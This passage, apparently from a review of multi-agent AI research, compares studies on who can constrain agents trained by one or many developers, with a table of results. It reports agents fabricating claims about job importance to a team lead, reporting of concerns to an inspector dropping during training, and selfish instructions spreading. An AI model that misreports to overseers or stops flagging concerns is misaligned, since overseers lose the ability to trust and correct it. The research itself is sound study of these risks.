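Loyalty within the organisation may also harm people outside it. In a test where agents could take control from a human committee, none did so at any stage. Early in training, at least one agent in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector, but from step 100 this happened in at most 7% of runs. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though they didn't test this explanation.

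### Who can impose a constraint?

A single developer that trains all the agents can impose a shared reward or a limit on divergence, because the agents have no separate owners who could remove it. *DICE*, *Avalon-M1* and *TeamTR* apply to this situation. *TeamTR* limits how far each model in a team moves from its previous policy. When the agents come from different developers, nobody has access to all the training. The table shows which studies include an agent that ignores the constraint or instruction under test.

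| Study | Who controls the agents | What is meant to restrain them | Does any agent ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Willis and colleagues** | Separate simulated users | An instruction to cooperate | Yes, and other users copy it |
| **Paliskara and colleagues** | One agent per user, all set up by the researchers | Instructions, a team lead, rules of the platform | No user could remove them |
| **Arumugam and colleagues** | One developer trains one player | Three penalties and a limit on distance | Yes, scripted opponents that don't learn |
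| **Xie and colleagues (*DICE*)** | One developer | Entropy and limits on distance | No |
| **Zarov and colleagues** | One developer | A collective reward | No agent trained on a separate reward |

None of the five studies trains a group of agents under a limit on policy distance and then lets one agent retrain on its own reward, as an owner who wanted to leave the group would do. The simulation by Willis and colleagues comes closest, because its users could drop the instruction to cooperate, and in large groups most did.

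In an intermediate case, many users rent assistants from the same company, which could train restraint into every copy even though the users have conflicting goals. The simulation suggests why this might not last. In the public goods game, Gemini's Selfish strategies still cooperated enough to keep welfare fairly high when they played one another, while GPT's brought it close to the minimum. Yet 65% of users in groups of 64 ended up with GPT and a Selfish instruction, and only 16% with Gemini and the same instruction. A company that trained restraint into its model would lose customers to one that didn't, unless all the companies had to follow the same rule.

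The owner of the shared resource has more power, because every agent has to use that resource, no matter who trained the agent. In one of Paliskara and colleagues' remedies for the computing budget, only a team lead could start or stop jobs. When the team lead was instructed to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight users got better results than the single agent did. Another remedy made agents read their peers' messages before committing to an action. Neither remedy requires access to anyone's model.

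Such rules limit what an agent can do but not what it tries to achieve. An agent can read a message and ignore it. If a lead ranks jobs by importance, each user gains by having their agent exaggerate how important its job is. Paliskara and colleagues found that some agents fabricated claims even though no user had told them to cheat. A resource owner would therefore need a way to check what agents report, or to charge them for the resources they use.
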